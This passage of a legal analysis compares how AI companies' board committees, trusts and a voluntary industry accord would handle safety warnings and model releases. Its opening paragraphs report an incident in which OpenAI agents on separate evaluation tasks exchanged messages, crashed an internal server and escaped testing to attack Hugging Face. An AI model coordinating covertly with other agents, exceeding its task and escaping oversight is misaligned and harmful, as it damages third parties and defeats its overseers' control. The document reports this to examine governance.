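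The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence of events. OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

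It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could probably have demanded better controls on the tests, but only if it had heard about the problem. It has access to board papers, but it would not learn of a problem from them if staff had left it out.

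OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. In August the company paused some work on its next model, Astra, and slowed the model's training while it added safeguards. Not For Private Gain describes these steps as the company's decisions and does not report that the committee ordered them.

The campaign mainly doubts that part-time directors can supervise such work without staff of their own. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone for this purpose. The committee can get help under the California conditions, which require the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

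Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as a supervisor. The inference is a little strong, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research.

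The overlap between the boards is a more serious weakness. The conditions required OpenAI to have at least one director besides Kolter who sat only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. By September 2026, with the deadline a few weeks away, OpenAI had not named one. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. Ordinary business ties like these do not usually make a director dependent under Delaware law, but a critic of the overlap would have hoped for directors without them.

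OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), called the final terms "a substantial improvement" but still regarded the restructuring as contrary to the charity's mission.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has seven members, like the board in the example. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is the president and chairs the board. The other five members, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, are from outside management.

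When Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and trained as a doctor, so he should understand the results of a biological-weapons test better than most directors. Anthropic noted when Liddell joined that he had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House. Neither is an AI researcher, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff or on advisers to tell them whether a test was sound.

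The committee's power over releases is less definite than that of OpenAI's committee. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier says the prospectus does not explicitly require management to leave release decisions to the board. If he is right, the committee can stop a model only if the board has delegated that power to it or if its two members persuade enough other directors, which would take two more votes at a fully attended board meeting.

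Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two needs both members present for a quorum and both votes to approve a decision. Either member can therefore block a decision, and the committee cannot act while one of them is unavailable.

Giving notice is simpler than at OpenAI because Narasimhan and Liddell are directors of the company that sells the model. An email to both reaches the whole committee, though not at a meeting, and either can take it straight to the board. If both ignored it and told nobody, only two of the seven directors would face a claim of bad faith, which is too few for a shareholder to sue without first asking the board to do so.

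### Why a trustee is not a director

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who are to make up a majority of the board. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors became a majority with Narasimhan's appointment.

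Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health, and the other trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Anthropic says the trustees chose the newest member, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

If a worried employee emailed Bernanke, a trustee, Anthropic would probably not have notice of the concern until he passed it to a director or an officer. He has no vote on the board and no director's right to inspect the company's records. He is not Anthropic's agent, because he neither runs the business nor works for the company. In law he resembles the representative of a large shareholder, and courts do not ordinarily treat a company as knowing whatever its shareholders know. The result could be different if Anthropic had told its staff or the public to take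 safety concerns to the trustees, because it would then have authorized them to receive such warnings.

A trustee also has no duty of oversight under *Caremark*. Trustees owe duties under the trust's own terms, but a shareholder of Anthropic could not easily sue one for ignoring the email. Vice Chancellor Laster held in *In re Sears Hometown* (2024) that when a controlling shareholder votes to change a company, it must not harm the company intentionally or through gross negligence, but that it is free not to vote. If that reasoning applies to the trust, trustees who did nothing would breach no duty to Anthropic's shareholders.

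The trust's power is also indirect in other ways. It does not manage daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which reports on the amended prospectus. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, although it could elect directors who would. The trust also cannot order the company to withdraw a model.

Telling a trustee can still be useful. The trust's four directors are a majority of the seven-member board, so they can form a quorum by themselves and outvote the others. If a trustee forwards the email to all four, it reaches enough directors to stop the release, and they know the trust can replace them if they ignore it. But these Class T directors owe the company and its shareholders the same duties as any other director, and they do not have to obey the trustees.

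It is less certain what the trustees would learn if nobody wrote to them. Under SB 53, employees' disclosures go to the developer's officers and directors, and the law does not mention trustees. The trust's original 2023 design entitled it to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, but a bad test result would not obviously count as such an action. The trustees might learn of a bad result from a director they had elected, since Laster accepted in *Kalisman* that a shareholder whose representative sits on a board is generally entitled to the same information as that director. He was thinking of directors whom everyone understands to represent an investor, so the rule may not extend to directors elected by the trust.

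### The founders' votes

Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, is to hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders could therefore outvote all the public shareholders. Investors could propose giving the company's safety committee a veto, but they could not pass the proposal if the founders opposed it.

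The founders cannot use this share to elect the trust's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The backgrounds of Shah, Cuéllar and Bernanke give that description some support, though a trust whose main job is choosing directors may need skill at judging people more than expertise in AI models.

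Anthropic says in the prospectus that the trust combines expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company declined to comment to Reuters. It has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. That warning would make it harder for investors to complain later about a cautious decision.

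According to KSL, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls the board, and Daniela Amodei sits on its nominating committee. KSL also describes how the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special votes have ended. Public shareholders angry about a safety failure would still have no vote on the majority that the trust chooses, and could normally replace only some of the other directors in any one year.

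### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have neither a nonprofit nor a trust above the board. A warning to one of their outside directors therefore raises much the same questions as the email in the example, except that founders can replace the directors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's. According to The Straits Times, SpaceX's share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. These boards could still vote to stop a release, but directors who did so against a founder's wishes might soon lose their seats.

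Alphabet has an audit and compliance committee, and Meta has an audit and risk oversight committee. The first Boeing case suggests that notice to a committee with such a broad remit carries less legal weight than notice to one responsible for model safety.

Alphabet's outside directors sit on the parent company's board, but subsidiaries such as Google build the models. If the legal developer is a subsidiary run entirely by executives, a company could argue that SB 53 does not require it to send employees' disclosures to the parent's outside directors. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

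SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors' duties. A 2025 Texas statute allows a listed company to require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of shares, so very few shareholders could bring an oversight claim over its AI unit.

### The White House Accord

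On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, SpaceX's AI unit, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- technical and operational controls on models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
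- an independent committee of the board.

The committee must oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors. It must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor, a common testing method, or what makes a committee independent.

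Anthropic's safety and risk committee seems to fit the description. OpenAI could cite Kolter's committee, although it belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the company's. Under the accord, Google, Meta and SpaceX would at least have a specific group of directors who should receive safety reports.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step and said the multiple layers of review should give people more confidence in the technology. According to the text, it may also make sense to turn the steps into law later.

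Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission is a precedent for a compulsory board committee. Unlike the accord, the settlement order was legally binding. It required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board, whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own.

### A voluntary promise as evidence

Breaking the accord is not in itself illegal. A shareholder could not use it to show that directors knowingly made the company break the law, and a report that the company was ignoring the accord would not be a red flag for lawbreaking.

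The accord could be much more useful to a shareholder who claims that the board had no system for hearing about dangerous models. Suppose the chief executive signs the accord, the board discusses it, and a year later the board still has no safety committee and receives no regular safety reports. The directors could hardly say that model safety was a minor matter or that they did not know what a monitoring system might look like. The minutes of that discussion would matter a great deal, because the chief executive's signature does not prove what the other directors knew.

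The same directors would have a good defence if they had chosen a different oversight system. Delaware law lets the board design that system, so a full board that discussed model safety at every meeting, and recorded why it preferred this to a committee, would be fairly safe from liability. A shareholder also could not treat the word "ensure" as a guarantee, because courts require directors to respond in good faith, not to succeed.

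A committee that does receive the auditors' reports creates evidence of what its directors knew. If an outside evaluator finds that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon, the report goes to directors whose stated job is to make sure someone deals with it. They would find it hard to deny knowing about the danger, and the minutes would be open to inspection.

The promise could also become enforceable in other ways. If a large developer writes the committee into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, it has to comply, and California's Attorney General can seek penalties if it doesn't. If a listed company tells investors that an independent committee reviews every audit when no such committee exists, the investors may have a claim for securities fraud. The Ninth Circuit held in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017) that investors could not sue over a breach of the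 company's ethics code, because such codes are aspirational. But a committee's existence is a matter of fact, so a company would struggle to dismiss a statement about it as aspirational.

Survivors of an attack could also use the accord in a negligence case, as evidence of the precautions that the industry considered reasonable. The signatories called the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", and the survivors' lawyer would probably quote that description to the jury.

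| Body | Members and independence | What it must be told | Can it stop a release? | Does telling it tell the company's board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board; the others also sat on the company's board in September 2026 | The chair receives what the company regularly shares with its board, and any other safety information it shares with the board | Yes | Not if only Kolter hears; an email to all members reaches several of the company's directors |
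| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Narasimhan and Liddell, both outside directors | As directors, employees' formal disclosures at least quarterly under SB 53 | Only if the board has delegated that power | It tells two of the seven directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five intended trustees with no financial stake | Major corporate changes, under the 2023 design | No, but it can replace a majority of the board | No, until a trustee passes the warning on |
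| Committees that Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit promised in the accord | Independent directors, with no agreed definition of independence | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors | The accord gives no express veto | It tells the committee's members |
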